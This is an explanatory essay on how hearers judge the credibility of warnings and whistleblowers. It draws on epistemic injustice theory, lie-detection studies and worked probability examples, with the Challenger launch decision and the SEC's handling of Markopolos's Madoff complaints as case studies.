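The official had poor reasons for his low estimates. It is harder to say whether a hearer who correctly follows her own evidence can still treat someone unjustly.

Suppose the hotel's day cleaners and night cleaners each make 100 complaints about safety, and 60 of each group's complaints are true. The inspectors, who work during the day, check 90% of the day cleaners' complaints but only 30% of the night cleaners', and record the rest as unfounded. The files will show that the inspectors upheld about 54 complaints from the day cleaners and 18 from the night cleaners. A new manager who reads the files will take these figures as evidence that the night cleaners are much less trustworthy.

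On Fricker's original account, the manager has made an innocent error, because she isn't resisting evidence and has no contempt for people who work at night. Several philosophers McWilliams discusses think this account excuses too much. Sanford Goldberg argues that racism or sexism can distort a person's evidence in a way she is in no position to discover, so she may be rational to doubt a speaker and still wrong him by doing so. Endre Begby adds that once someone has absorbed a misleading belief about a group, it rationally affects how she interprets new evidence, so following the evidence won't necessarily correct it. Elizabeth Anderson points out that people who mix mainly with one another come to see the world alike, so what outsiders tell them may make no sense to them.

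Fricker has replied that structural injustice can occur without individual prejudice, but only by preventing people from speaking. In her view, once someone speaks, any injustice involves a prejudiced hearer. McWilliams doubts that this reply accounts for Anderson's case. It doesn't account well for the night cleaners either, since they have spoken and the manager has no prejudice, yet they get less credibility than they deserve.

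The disagreement is largely about whether an injustice needs somebody at fault. If it does, the manager has treated nobody unjustly, although whoever designed the inspections may have. If it doesn't, a night cleaner can complain of injustice without accusing the manager of anything. The files are wrong in either case. Inspecting a random sample of the complaints that were closed without a check would correct them, but blaming the manager won't.

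Lackey offers a partial solution. She holds that people are responsible for evidence they should have had as well as evidence they do have. Her example is a daughter who is supposed to make sure the cat is indoors at night but is busy texting and assumes it is without looking. Similarly, the manager may be at fault if she could easily have asked how the inspectors closed a complaint. But it is hard to decide how much a hearer should check, because nobody can investigate the origins of every statistic they use.

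The figures might instead be accurate. Night cleaners may be wrong more often because the corridors are dark. The manager would then be right to trust an unknown night cleaner less than an unknown day cleaner. But she would be wrong to be just as doubtful of a night cleaner who carries a torch and has a photograph of the crack. An average is useful for judging someone when the hearer knows nothing else about them, but she can usually learn more by asking.

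*Medical misogyny*, which applies Fricker's ideas to women's healthcare in the UK, notes that a hearer who thinks someone lacks credibility may not ask for her views at all. This leaves no refused complaint or note expressing doubt in the files, so a study of how hearers respond to testimony will miss it.

### What an ignored group can learn

People who ignore a group also miss what its members know. In *Epistemic Advantage on the Margin*, the philosopher Jingyi Wu uses computer simulations to show that the ignored group can end up better informed than the group that ignores it. The simulated people repeatedly choose between two options without knowing which is better. They try the one they currently favour, share the results and revise their beliefs. The marginalised group learns from everyone's results, but the dominant group ignores or discounts those of the marginalised group.

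A simpler calculation shows part of the reason. Suppose five people from each group check a slope for signs of a landslide, and each check has a 70% chance of being right. The dominant group counts only its own five checks, goes with the majority, and is right about 84% of the time. The marginalised group counts all ten, tosses a coin if they are evenly split, and is right about 90% of the time. Its members are no more observant than the others, but they have more evidence.

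In Wu's simulations, people stop testing an option once they think it is worse, so a run of bad luck can make a group abandon the better option for good. Sharing more evidence doesn't always help, because unlucky results can spread quickly through a well-connected group. Counting more results therefore isn't the only source of the advantage in the simulations.

The conclusion depends on the marginalised group being able to see the dominant group's results. It often can't in an organisation where managers share findings only with other managers. A cleaner who never sees the engineers' reports has only the cleaners' observations to go on, and may know less than the engineers even though they ignore her. The model also assumes that the groups are equally good at gathering evidence and that nobody punishes anyone for sharing it. Being better informed doesn't give the marginalised group any power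 to act, either. If the dominant group decides whether to evacuate the village, everybody may suffer from its mistake.

### Gender and whistleblowing

Whistleblowers are insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Kenny and Batishcheva (2025), in *Whistleblowing as disclosure injustice*, argue that a whistleblower's gender, race or class can affect what happens. People often discuss whistleblowers without making these distinctions. Kenny and Batishcheva concentrate on gender and use "disclosure injustice" for two problems. Hearers may find some whistleblowers less credible because of who they are, and organisations may give some of them less support in coming forward. A company that trained its managers to believe women could still have a reporting system that only senior, mostly male employees felt safe using.

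The evidence on how gender matters is mixed. Whistleblowers Blog's *Research points to gender disparities in whistleblower retaliation* describes an experiment in which a colleague called either Kate or Kevin raised a moral objection in identical words. Kate received more backlash. A powerful position helped protect Kevin but not Kate, which counts against any simple theory that rank makes up for gender.

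*Women Speaking Up* (Featherstone and Xu, 2025), a report on whistleblowing in Australia, found instead that men and women suffered reprisals at the same rate, though women were more likely to face harassment and bullying. Women were also more likely to report that someone was putting people in danger, while men were more likely to report fraud or corruption. These findings don't necessarily contradict the experiment, which kept the words the same. If organisations respond differently to these two kinds of report, comparing all the men with all the women could hide an effect of gender or create the appearance of one. Neither source directly measures whether hearers believed the reporters, and an employer may retaliate against a woman because he believes her.

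Kenny and Batishcheva find that "collective shields" help whistleblowers who are vulnerable to reprisals. The idea is that someone who speaks as part of a group, or with a group's support, is harder to dismiss or punish than someone who speaks alone. Kenny (2024) also describes women whistleblowers who found their own ways to defend their disclosures and use their employers' attacks to their own advantage.

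Support from colleagues can protect a whistleblower without making her claim any more probable. If one nurse saw a surgeon operate while drunk, and nineteen colleagues who weren't there sign her letter, the hospital will find it harder to punish her, but it still has only one eyewitness. The letter should say who saw what. Otherwise the hospital might discover that most of the signatories saw nothing and wrongly conclude that nobody did.

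## How manner, motive and mental health are used to judge a reporter

When the handyman warns the hotel manager about the balcony, she may notice that he won't meet her eye, remember that she refused him a pay rise last month, and know from the receptionist that he has been seeing a psychiatrist. People often use facts like these to decide whether to believe someone, even though none of them is about the balcony.

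### Manner

American courts tell jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand", which assumes that jurors can learn something from it. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, tested that assumption by combining the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths. In a typical study, 41 people each judged short statements by 16 strangers, usually knowing nothing else about them. About half the statements were lies. On average the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

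Suppose 1,000 people bring warnings to their managers, and 100 of them are lying. If the managers do as well as the people in these studies, they will suspect 47 of the liars and 351 of the honest people. About 12% of the people they suspect will be liars, compared with 10% of the whole group. So a manager's impression that the handyman is lying should barely raise her estimate of the chance that he is.

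Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes later work in which Bond and DePaulo looked at individual judges. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones, and the best score, about 75%, was no higher than the best score that guessing would have produced among so many people.

*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig, 2011) discusses one explanation for why people fail to detect lies, which is that they have a false idea of how liars behave. For example, Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. Another explanation is that liars don't behave very differently from people telling the truth. A review of 158 possible signs of lying found that most had no connection with it, and the others were mostly weak.

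An honest person who is afraid of not being believed may look much like the popular picture of a liar, tormented by guilt and the fear of exposure. Bond and DePaulo found some evidence for this. Judges classed 57% of statements as true when the speakers had no special reason to want to be believed, and 53% when they did. The gap was wider when judges watched video without sound (54% versus 47%), but motivation made no clear difference to whether speakers sounded honest.

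This is only indirect evidence about emotion, because the researchers compared separate studies and didn't measure how upset anyone was. When they allowed for other differences between the studies, the overall gap also fell to about 1.5 percentage points. But if the explanation is right, a nurse whose hands shake while she reports a surgeon may look less honest because she has more to lose.

Judges did worst with silent video, when they were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for sound alone and 54% for video with sound. They also did better with a written transcript than with silent video, so a hearer who distrusts someone's face may lose little by asking for the same account in writing. Judges who had seen the speaker before were slightly more accurate, at 56% compared with 52% in the experiments that tested this.

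These studies mostly measured quick impressions of strangers, and the judges couldn't check anything. An investigator who can question a witness for an hour and then look at the records isn't limited to 54% accuracy. But even a perfect lie detector would only show whether the reporter was sincere, and a sincere reporter can be wrong, like the driver's neighbour who mistook a pebble for a brake fault.

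### Motive

A laboratory technician tells an inspector that her company has altered its safety tests. The company replies that she is bitter because it didn't promote her. If that is true, her bitterness gives her a reason to lie. But it may also explain why she came forward when her colleagues kept quiet, since someone who no longer hopes for promotion has less to lose by telling the truth.

The inspector needs to compare these effects. Suppose there are 100,000 contented technicians and 100,000 resentful ones, and 1% of each group know of altered tests. In this example, a contented technician would report real tampering one time in ten and invent it one time in 10,000. A resentful one would report it six times in ten and invent it one time in 1,000.

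| | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented technicians | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| Resentful technicians | 600 | 99 | 86% |

Resentment makes a false report ten times as likely here, but it also makes a true report six times as likely, so the inspector should trust a resentful technician only slightly less. If resentment made a false report a hundred times as likely, only 38% of the resentful technicians' reports would be true. To judge how much the grudge matters, the inspector therefore has to ask how easily the technician could get away with a lie. If she names a machine and the day it recorded a different result, someone can check within an hour, so she would be foolish to invent it.

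Her motive matters even less once she produces the evidence. If she hands over a printout that contradicts the published result, the inspector can compare it with the machine's memory, and her feelings about the company won't change the number stored there. Her grudge could still affect which printouts she hands over. She may have left out a second test that explained the first, so the inspector should ask the company for the complete set.

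A rival's interest works similarly. A ladder manufacturer would be glad to say that a competitor's ladders break, whether or not they do. But he may also be the only person with a reason to buy thirty of them and test them until they fail. If he publishes his method, others can repeat the test without trusting him.

People often make two mistakes when they discuss motive. One is to examine only the reporter's motive. If the technician's missed promotion counts against her, the laboratory director's wish to keep his job should count against his denial. The other is to ignore the order of events. The company may be able to show the inspector a folder of furious emails from the technician, but if she wrote them after it demoted her for complaining, they are weak evidence of why she complained.

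### What a sacrifice shows

People tend to be impressed when someone gives up money or a career to deliver a warning. Bond and DePaulo remark that people think truths are most virtuous when they go against the speaker's interests. A sacrifice can be what economists call a costly signal, an act that reveals something about a person because anyone else would lose too much by faking it.

Suppose a waiter at the hotel says that the balcony of room 214 is unsafe. The manager thinks there is a 60% chance that he means it and a 50% chance that he can tell a safe balcony from an unsafe one, so she puts the chance that he is reliable at 30%. With the same 1% prior and 10% chance that an unreliable person would name this balcony as before, she should be about 5% sure that he is right. He then resigns because she won't close the balcony, which convinces her completely that he means it. Her estimate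 that he is reliable rises to 50%, and she should now be about 10% sure that the balcony is unsafe.

If he also gave up his pension, she would have no reason to find his warning more credible. She already believes he is sincere, and the size of his sacrifice doesn't show whether he knows anything about balconies. (It might be indirect evidence if she thinks he would have taken a second look before resigning.) The same applies to employees of AI companies who give up shares to speak freely.

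A reporter can also give up less than it seems. An accountant who resigns because she thinks her firm is about to collapse loses only a few months' salary if she is right, since the job would have ended anyway. Her resignation is still good evidence of what she believes, because she would have expected to lose much more if she thought the firm was sound. But someone who praises her for giving up twenty years of pay is assuming that she is wrong about the firm.

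A large sacrifice does not show that the reporter is certain. An engineer might resign and give up $200,000 to warn people about a dam that he thinks has a 5% chance of failing, because thousands of people live below it. If his listeners take his resignation to mean he is sure the dam will fail, they may later wrongly accuse him of a false alarm if it holds. They would do better to ask him how likely he thinks a failure is.

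People who make no sacrifice may be just as sincere. A technician might keep her job because she has children to support, or because she would lose access to the test results if she left. An anonymous reporter can't easily show that he has given anything up.

### When a true report sounds like a delusion

Martha Mitchell, the wife of President Richard Nixon's attorney general, John Mitchell, repeatedly said that there was corruption in the White House. She also said that she had been held in a California hotel to stop her from talking to reporters. *Beliefs About Delusions* (Bell, Halligan and Ellis, 2003) reports that mental health practitioners took her claims of corruption as evidence of delusions until the Watergate investigation proved her right. In 1975 James McCord, one of the Watergate burglars, confirmed her story about the hotel. The psychologist Brendan Maher named the Martha Mitchell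 effect after her. It occurs when a clinician mistakes a patient's accurate but improbable account for a symptom of mental illness.

Bell and colleagues explain why this is hard to avoid. Psychiatrists distinguish bizarre delusions, whose content is impossible, from non-bizarre ones, whose content is improbable. Non-bizarre delusions include beliefs about being followed, poisoned or deceived, all of which do happen to people. To decide whether such a belief is false, a psychiatrist may have to judge whether a patient's husband is having an affair or her colleagues are plotting against her. The evidence may be limited, and the psychiatrist can't gather much of it in a consulting room. Bell and colleagues say clinicians understandably make little effort to check. It is also unclear whether they should require proof beyond reasonable doubt or go by the balance of probabilities.

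Suppose 100 patients at a clinic say that their colleagues are plotting against them, and ten of them are right. A psychiatrist who diagnoses a delusion in every case will be right 90% of the time. If he never contacts anyone at a patient's workplace, he won't find out about the ten he misdiagnosed. Those ten will probably reject the diagnosis, but so will many of the deluded patients, and he may take every rejection as a further symptom.

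Bell and colleagues cite studies in which psychiatrists often disagreed about which beliefs were bizarre. A clinician is supposed to ask whether other people in the patient's culture share the belief, but usually has only friends and colleagues to go by, and so might underestimate how common it is. In a 1998 British survey, for example, 41% of respondents believed in communication with the dead.

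### How much a diagnosis should count

Some alarming reports do come from delusions. After a car crash in 1995, a British man named Alan Davies became convinced that his wife had died and that an impostor had taken her place. His wife had survived. Davies had Capgras syndrome, a disorder in which people believe that someone close to them has been replaced. Anyone who knew this would have had good reason to doubt him when he said that the woman in his house wasn't his wife. Bell and colleagues also mention evidence that paranoid patients tend to jump to conclusions on probability problems, so a history of paranoia is a reason to check more carefully how a reporter reached a conclusion.

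How much weight a diagnosis deserves depends on what the reporter is claiming. If a woman who has had delusions of persecution says that her neighbours are pumping gas into her flat, a fire officer has reason to doubt her claim about the neighbours but much less reason to doubt that she smells gas, and he can test for gas with a meter. Many diagnoses have no obvious bearing on a report; an accountant with depression, for example, can still notice that two columns don't match.

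Odd beliefs are also less unusual than people might assume. Harper, in *Realising the Potential of General Population Research*, notes findings that beliefs psychiatrists would consider delusional are not rare in the general population. If a company searched for odd beliefs among the colleagues of an employee who had reported fraud, it would probably find some.

Even a correct diagnosis of delusion doesn't prove that the belief is false. *Delusion* (Sullivan-Bissett, 2024) describes delusions as beliefs that a person forms on inadequate evidence and keeps despite evidence against them. A man might become certain that his wife is unfaithful because three red cars passed the house, and she might in fact be having an affair. His disordered reasoning makes his certainty very weak evidence of an affair, but it doesn't show that she is faithful.

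### How employers use a whistleblower's distress

An employer may be able to discredit a whistleblower by suggesting that they are unstable, even without a diagnosis. In interviews with 22 whistleblowers from the United States and Europe, several said they thought their employers had used their mental health against them after they spoke up.

One of them, who goes by the pseudonym Peter, was a senior risk executive at a large British bank. He repeatedly warned of dangerous lending and lost his job in 2005. When he took legal action, the bank's auditors wrote a report that was supposed to be about his allegations. According to Peter, it was mostly about him and concluded that he was unreasonable and too emotional. In the following months he drank heavily, hardly slept and couldn't think clearly.

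Ernst, a Swiss whistleblower, published data on how his bank helped wealthy clients evade tax. He says prosecutors demanded three psychological evaluations by psychiatrists appointed by a Zurich court. He refused, partly because he couldn't bring a lawyer or an independent psychologist, and he believed the aim was to make him look mentally ill.

The interviewers found many of the whistleblowers through advocacy groups and other whistleblowers, so the interviews can't show how common the tactic is. They also give only the whistleblowers' side, and an employer may sometimes have been worried about an employee who really was ill. But the order of events helps here, as it did with the technician's emails. Peter's breakdown came after his warnings about lending, so it can't explain why he gave them.

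Whistleblowers who become ill can describe their illness in court to show how much harm the retaliation did, but this gives the employer a reason to call them unstable. If they hide it, the employer seems to have done no harm. Another whistleblower, Tudor, was off work with depression for three years, and he and his wife told friends only that he had taken a redundancy package. Others tried not to show anger because they feared people would take it as a sign of madness.

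### How disbelief can lower credibility further

People whose warnings have been dismissed often repeat them, more loudly and to more people. Their emails get longer, and their colleagues start to avoid them. Whistleblowers in *In the Grip of King Kong* described retaliation with images of violence, solitude and professional isolation. Isolation can make their accounts less accurate, because nobody is left to point out mistakes or tell them what has changed since they last saw the files. One of the 22 whistleblowers, Michael, remembered going over his case all day at home on sick leave, and said that people in that position can become self-obsessed and somewhat paranoid. Someone who first meets a reporter at this stage may think the original dismissal was sensible.

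Persistence can be a sign of good evidence or of fixation. Suppose 100 people each send a company a warning, and it dismisses them all without explaining why. Twenty of them are right, twenty are wrong and fixated, and sixty are wrong but willing to let it go. A year later, only the first two groups are still writing. A manager may notice that the proportion of fixated people has risen from 20% to 50%, but the proportion who are right has risen by as much. If the company had explained what it checked, the replies might have helped to separate the two groups. Someone with good evidence could point out, for example, that the company had tested the wrong valve, while someone with a fixation would be more likely to ignore the explanation.

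Fricker describes such a loop in the case of Marge Sherwood, who correctly suspected Tom Ripley of murder. Because the men around her keep dismissing her, Marge becomes upset and half-articulate, and she starts to resemble the hysterical woman they took her for. Fricker allows that the father of Marge's fiancé isn't irrational to treat this behaviour as confirmation. But she says it can't justify his first judgement, because he made it before he had this evidence.

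Marge loses credibility, but she is still right about Ripley. *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice* (De Bruin, 2025) instead examines cases where disbelieving someone makes a low opinion of their abilities come true. De Bruin compares these cases to a bank run, in which a false rumour that a bank is insolvent leads so many depositors to withdraw their money that the bank fails. His two main mechanisms come from research on employment and work more slowly than those described above.

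The first is a theoretical model by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury. In the model, employers assume, without good reason, that workers of colour are less likely than white workers to have invested in skills, so they demand more proof of qualifications from them. Training is then less likely to pay off for workers of colour, and some of them sensibly do less of it. This makes the employers' assumption true, and they can defend it by pointing to real differences in skill.

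The second comes from a field study of cashiers in a French grocery chain by Glover, Pallais and Pariente. Cashiers of North African or sub-Saharan African origin scanned items more slowly under prejudiced managers than under unprejudiced ones, probably because prejudiced managers interacted with them less and cashiers work faster when supervised. Under unprejudiced managers, minority cashiers did better than majority cashiers. Across the firm, the two groups performed equally well, apparently because the chain held minority applicants to a higher standard.

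De Bruin admits that he knows of no similar experiment in jobs that consist mainly of producing knowledge, so applying the finding to people who give warnings is an extrapolation, though a plausible one. If managers think a safety officer is incompetent, they may stop sending her their reports and inviting her to their meetings, and after two years she will know less about the plant than her colleagues do.

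De Bruin adds that people whom others persistently undervalue may lose confidence in their ability to know things, and so stop trying to learn or to share what they know. This is hard to detect, because by then others' low opinion of them is accurate. He thinks this opinion therefore doesn't wrong them as knowers in Fricker's sense, although it may do them more harm. If a safety officer's warning is out of date because someone took her off a mailing list, her manager is right to give it less weight, but he should also find out who removed her.

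## How organisations and regulators handle warnings

A technician at a chemical plant tells her supervisor that a pressure relief valve is stuck. The supervisor knows her and has seen the valve, but if he reports it, the plant may stop production on his shift. He tells the safety officer, who has forty other reports on her desk. She knows which kinds of report usually turn out to be right, but she has never worked on a valve. She sends an engineer to look. He understands the valve better than anyone else in the chain, but he approved it last year and would have to admit a mistake if he confirmed the fault. The plant manager then decides whether to shut the plant down. She has the most to lose either way and knows only what she has read in the engineer's summary.

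Organisations often call the steps in handling a warning intake, triage (deciding which reports to look into first), investigation and escalation. The people who decide whether to pass a report up have more incentive to close it. A safety officer who sends her manager a false alarm will be remembered for it, whereas if she closes a true report about a faulty valve, probably nobody will notice unless the valve fails, and then several people will share the blame.

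### What each layer removes

Suppose each of the four people responds correctly to a true warning with probability 0.7. The chance that all four do is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Most true warnings are therefore lost, but the layers also remove false ones. Suppose the plant gets 10,000 warnings over the years, of which 100 are true, and each person lets a false one through with probability 0.2.

| Layers passed | True warnings left | False warnings left | Share that are true |
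|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One | 70 | 1,980 | 3% |
| Two | 49 | 396 | 11% |
| Three | 34 | 79 | 30% |
| Four | 24 | 16 | 60% |

Someone who sees only the last row will think the system works well, because most of the warnings that get through are true and the 76 true warnings lost on the way up don't appear there. Removing three of the layers would let 46 of those through, but someone would then have to deal with nearly 2,000 false alarms. Adding a second, separate chain of the same kind would raise the chance that a true warning gets through at least once from 24% to 42%, while letting through only about 16 more false ones.

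The 24% figure assumes that each person decides independently. If everyone passes on the clearest 70% of true warnings and nobody passes on the rest, 70% will reach the top. Most organisations probably fall between these two figures, because a clearly written report is more likely to be passed on at every layer. The calculation also doesn't include the possibility that a warning reaches the top but is changed on the way.

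### The engineers' objection to launching Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching in the cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later questioned the people involved and published much of their testimony.

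NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. Contractors such as Thiokol were at Level IV. They answered to project managers at Level III, including Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, and his boss Stanley Reinartz. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters was at Level I.

Information about the O-rings had been getting lost in this chain for some time. Since 1982, NASA had classed them as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a 1985 flight returned with a damaged ring, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches, which Mulloy waived six times in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the Commission found no mention of the problem in several inches of paperwork for the final launch. It also found that as the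 joint problems grew more serious, NASA had minimised them in briefings to management.

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the air would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch, and they asked for a telephone conference with NASA. Two NASA managers on the first call understood it differently. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, and he advised Reinartz to alert Aldrich. Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions, and he confirmed to the Commission that it was his decision not to take the matter to Level II.

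In a second call that evening, the engineers presented their data, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at which the O-rings had flown. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk privately. Arnold Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, and his fellow engineer Roger Boisjoly showed them photographs. Both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". After about half an hour, Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching.

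NASA's managers took this as agreement between two organisations, but the two opinions weren't independent. Lund testified that the reaction from Mulloy and Hardy had made him wonder what he had missed. If that helped to change his mind, NASA was deferring to a contractor that had partly deferred to NASA. Mason said the remarks made little difference to him. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly still disagreed, but he thought he had already done all he could. Another Thiokol engineer, Allan McDonald, had spent the break arguing for a delay with Mulloy and Reinartz in person, so those two at least had reason not to take the silence as agreement.

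About fifteen minutes after the conference ended, Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by telephone and told him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in high seas. He did not mention the argument about the O-rings. Mulloy's explanation for this omission was that NASA's written launch criteria required a discussion of the weather at sea but did not cover the temperature of the joint. He considered the joint a Level III issue that Level III had resolved. The rules therefore led him to report a risk to some parachutes but not a risk to the crew. William Lucas, the director of the Marshall centre, heard at about five the next morning that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone now agreed there was no problem.

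The Commission concluded that the people who made the final decision would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. Lucas said that he would have objected if he had known how many of the engineers were opposed. He had a strong motive to say this after the accident, but the claim is plausible, because hearing that some people had a concern, since resolved, is very different from hearing that nearly all the engineers who know the joint are against launching.

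### How clear the evidence was

Thiokol's best evidence came from the January 1985 flight that set the 53°F record. Gas had got past the first O-ring in two joints and left jet-black grease around almost a third of one joint's circumference. Boisjoly had inspected the parts himself. His physical explanation was that cold rubber stiffens and takes longer to press into the gap. He compared this to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

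Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight launched at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had left much more soot, and that the soot was blacker. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported that NASA officials told the Commission they had rejected the original recommendation because the data "didn't hold together".

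They had a point, since two flights can differ for many reasons. But the warm flight showed only that cold wasn't the sole cause of leaks, just as lung cancer in non-smokers doesn't show that smoking is safe. Mulloy also had his own data, including two tests in which an O-ring sealed at 30°F, though in a test device instead of a real joint. Thiokol's managers recalled tests in which O-rings still sealed with large pieces cut out of them.

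The shuttle's 24 successful flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if every flight had a 3% chance of disaster, there would be a 48% chance that all 24 would succeed. None of them had launched in weather as cold as it was for Challenger's final flight.

The recommended limit of 53°F was also open to criticism, because it was the lowest temperature Thiokol had experience with and nobody had calculated that the seals would fail below it. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it. McDonald could see why NASA questioned the 53°F figure, but he didn't understand how it could accept a launch below 40°F, when he doubted that the whole motor was qualified even down to 40°F.

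When someone asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he couldn't, but he said he knew the cold was "away from goodness". He and Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how well the rings sprang back. An organisation that hasn't run the tests an engineer wants can't reasonably count the missing results against him.

Boisjoly and Lund both testified that NASA normally launched only after proof of safety, but that during the call the rule had somehow switched to launching unless someone proved danger. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund said. This switch could decide whether the shuttle flew even if everyone agreed on the risk. If everyone on the call had put the chance of the joint failing at 10%, nobody could have proved the launch either safe or unsafe, so the shuttle would have stayed on the ground under the first rule and flown under the second.

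The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, showed how demanding that standard was. Boisjoly agreed that he had been looking for proof that the seal would fail. Feynman pointed out that five of the seals hadn't failed, so Boisjoly would have been wrong if he had proved that they all would. Even an engineer who was right about the danger couldn't have met the standard, and trusting Boisjoly more wouldn't have changed that.

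### Harry Markopolos and the SEC

In December 2008 the financier Bernard Madoff confessed to running a multi-billion-dollar Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays existing investors with money from new ones. Harry Markopolos, a former money manager, had sent versions of the same complaint about Madoff to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The SEC's Boston office forwarded the 2001 version to New York, where staff decided a day later not to pursue it, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009).

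The 2005 version listed about 30 red flags. Some concerned Madoff's returns, which were too good and far too steady, and others concerned the unrealistic volume of options he claimed to trade. This time the New York office opened an investigation. One supervisor thought the alleged fraud was so large that they had to look at it. But in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), the Inspector General told the Senate that the enforcement staff expressed disbelief almost immediately.

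Their doubts were partly about how much Markopolos could know. Simona Suh, the attorney assigned to the case, told the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) under oath that her one concern was that he wasn't an insider and had no personal knowledge of the fraud. But most of his argument was that the published figures couldn't be right, which an outsider can check as well as an insider. His lack of inside knowledge would have mattered if he had claimed to have seen Madoff's books. Suh was right that red flags aren't proof. But the SEC, unlike Markopolos, could demand the trading records that would settle the matter, so his lack of proof was a reason to get them.

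Peter Lamore, an examiner who had inspected Madoff's firm the previous summer, questioned Markopolos's expertise and motive. In an email that the SEC later released, he wrote that Markopolos wanted to make money by uncovering the alleged fraud, was "on a fishing expedition" and didn't understand Madoff's operations as well as the examiners did. But much of the examiners' understanding came from Madoff's account statements and their discussions with him about his strategy, and a fraudster can usually make his explanation fit the details better than an outsider can.

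Markopolos may well have wanted a reward. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, name him as the only whistleblower in their sample whose sole motive might have been money. That was a poor reason to doubt a complaint that the SEC could check against other people's records. Suh testified that the question of a bounty did not affect her. The Boston office said that some of Markopolos's tips had led to very good cases and others to nothing, and that he had very good sources but tended to believe whatever they told him. Suh thought the successes made him more credible. She asked a colleague whether they should contact the people Markopolos had named in his report, and the colleague said no. Markopolos also offered to travel to New York, but as far as Suh knew, nobody met him.

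The staff also believed that colleagues had already looked into the matter. Lamore described the claims as "basically the same allegations we have heard before". Markopolos had called it highly likely that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme and unlikely that he was front-running, which means trading ahead of his customers' orders. The earlier examinations had concentrated on front-running. Like the officials who turned down the geologist, the staff could point to a series of earlier decisions, but none had tested the claim in front of them.

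Yet SEC staff repeatedly came close to discovering the fraud. Kotz describes several occasions when third-party evidence could have exposed it.

- In 1992 the SEC obtained records that belonged to an independent depository, but it got them from Madoff.
- One team of examiners drafted a letter asking for independent trading data. They never sent it, because they thought the reply would take too long to review.
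- Another team asked the institution through which Madoff claimed to clear his trades about his activity over a certain period. It replied that there had been none, and nobody followed this up.
- The enforcement staff asked whether Madoff had held any options on a particular date, learned that he hadn't, and took no further steps.

None of this required anyone to trust Markopolos. Suh had never worked on a Ponzi scheme case, and Benefits Canada quotes the Inspector General's finding that she had joined the SEC 19 months before getting this one. Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009) reports that one of her colleagues admitted "a little mystery" remained about Madoff's operations, but thought a Ponzi scheme unlikely from what they had seen. Kotz found no evidence that anyone working on the case had an improper connection to Madoff, or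 that senior officials had interfered.

The replies that reported no trades were a warning sign even without the hindsight the Inspector General had. Several private firms looked at the same red flags at the time and decided not to invest. Their decision was easier because an investor can walk away on a suspicion, while a regulator needs evidence that will stand up in court. They also had their own money at risk.

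The failed investigations may have done more harm than ignoring the complaint would have. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and this reassured some of them because they didn't know the SEC had never properly looked for a Ponzi scheme. Kotz was considering several changes to how the SEC handled tips, such as having someone with relevant experience read each tip before staff closed it, and recording who closed it and why.

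### How often investigators uphold reports

The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. The number of awards doesn't show how many tips were true, because the SEC pays one only if a tip leads to a penalty. Critics say a team of 30 to 50 people sifts these tips, so each person would have two or three to review every working day. A 30-point analysis of options trading would be hard to judge at that pace.

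Beri and Baker argue that financial rewards are worth having even if they attract false tips, because the harm depends on how often a false tip leads to a penalty. This is true of the effect on honest companies, which have less reason to obey the law if they expect to be fined anyway. But false tips also take up staff time, so a reward could make the office that receives tips slower to notice true ones unless it also hired more people.

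Reports inside companies are fewer and more often upheld. NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, has a database of 2.37 million reports from 4,052 organisations. According to *Whistleblowing* (2026), the median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025. The share of reports that public companies upheld ranged from 42% in North America to 47% in the Asia-Pacific region (NAVEX, 2025). A manager who opens a report should therefore initially put the chance that it will be upheld much closer to even than to the hotel manager's one in a hundred.

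Companies were most likely to uphold reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property, according to NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026). They upheld 83% of these reports, compared with 56% of those about global trade. One likely reason is that physical threats, such as a blocked fire exit, are often easy to check in person.

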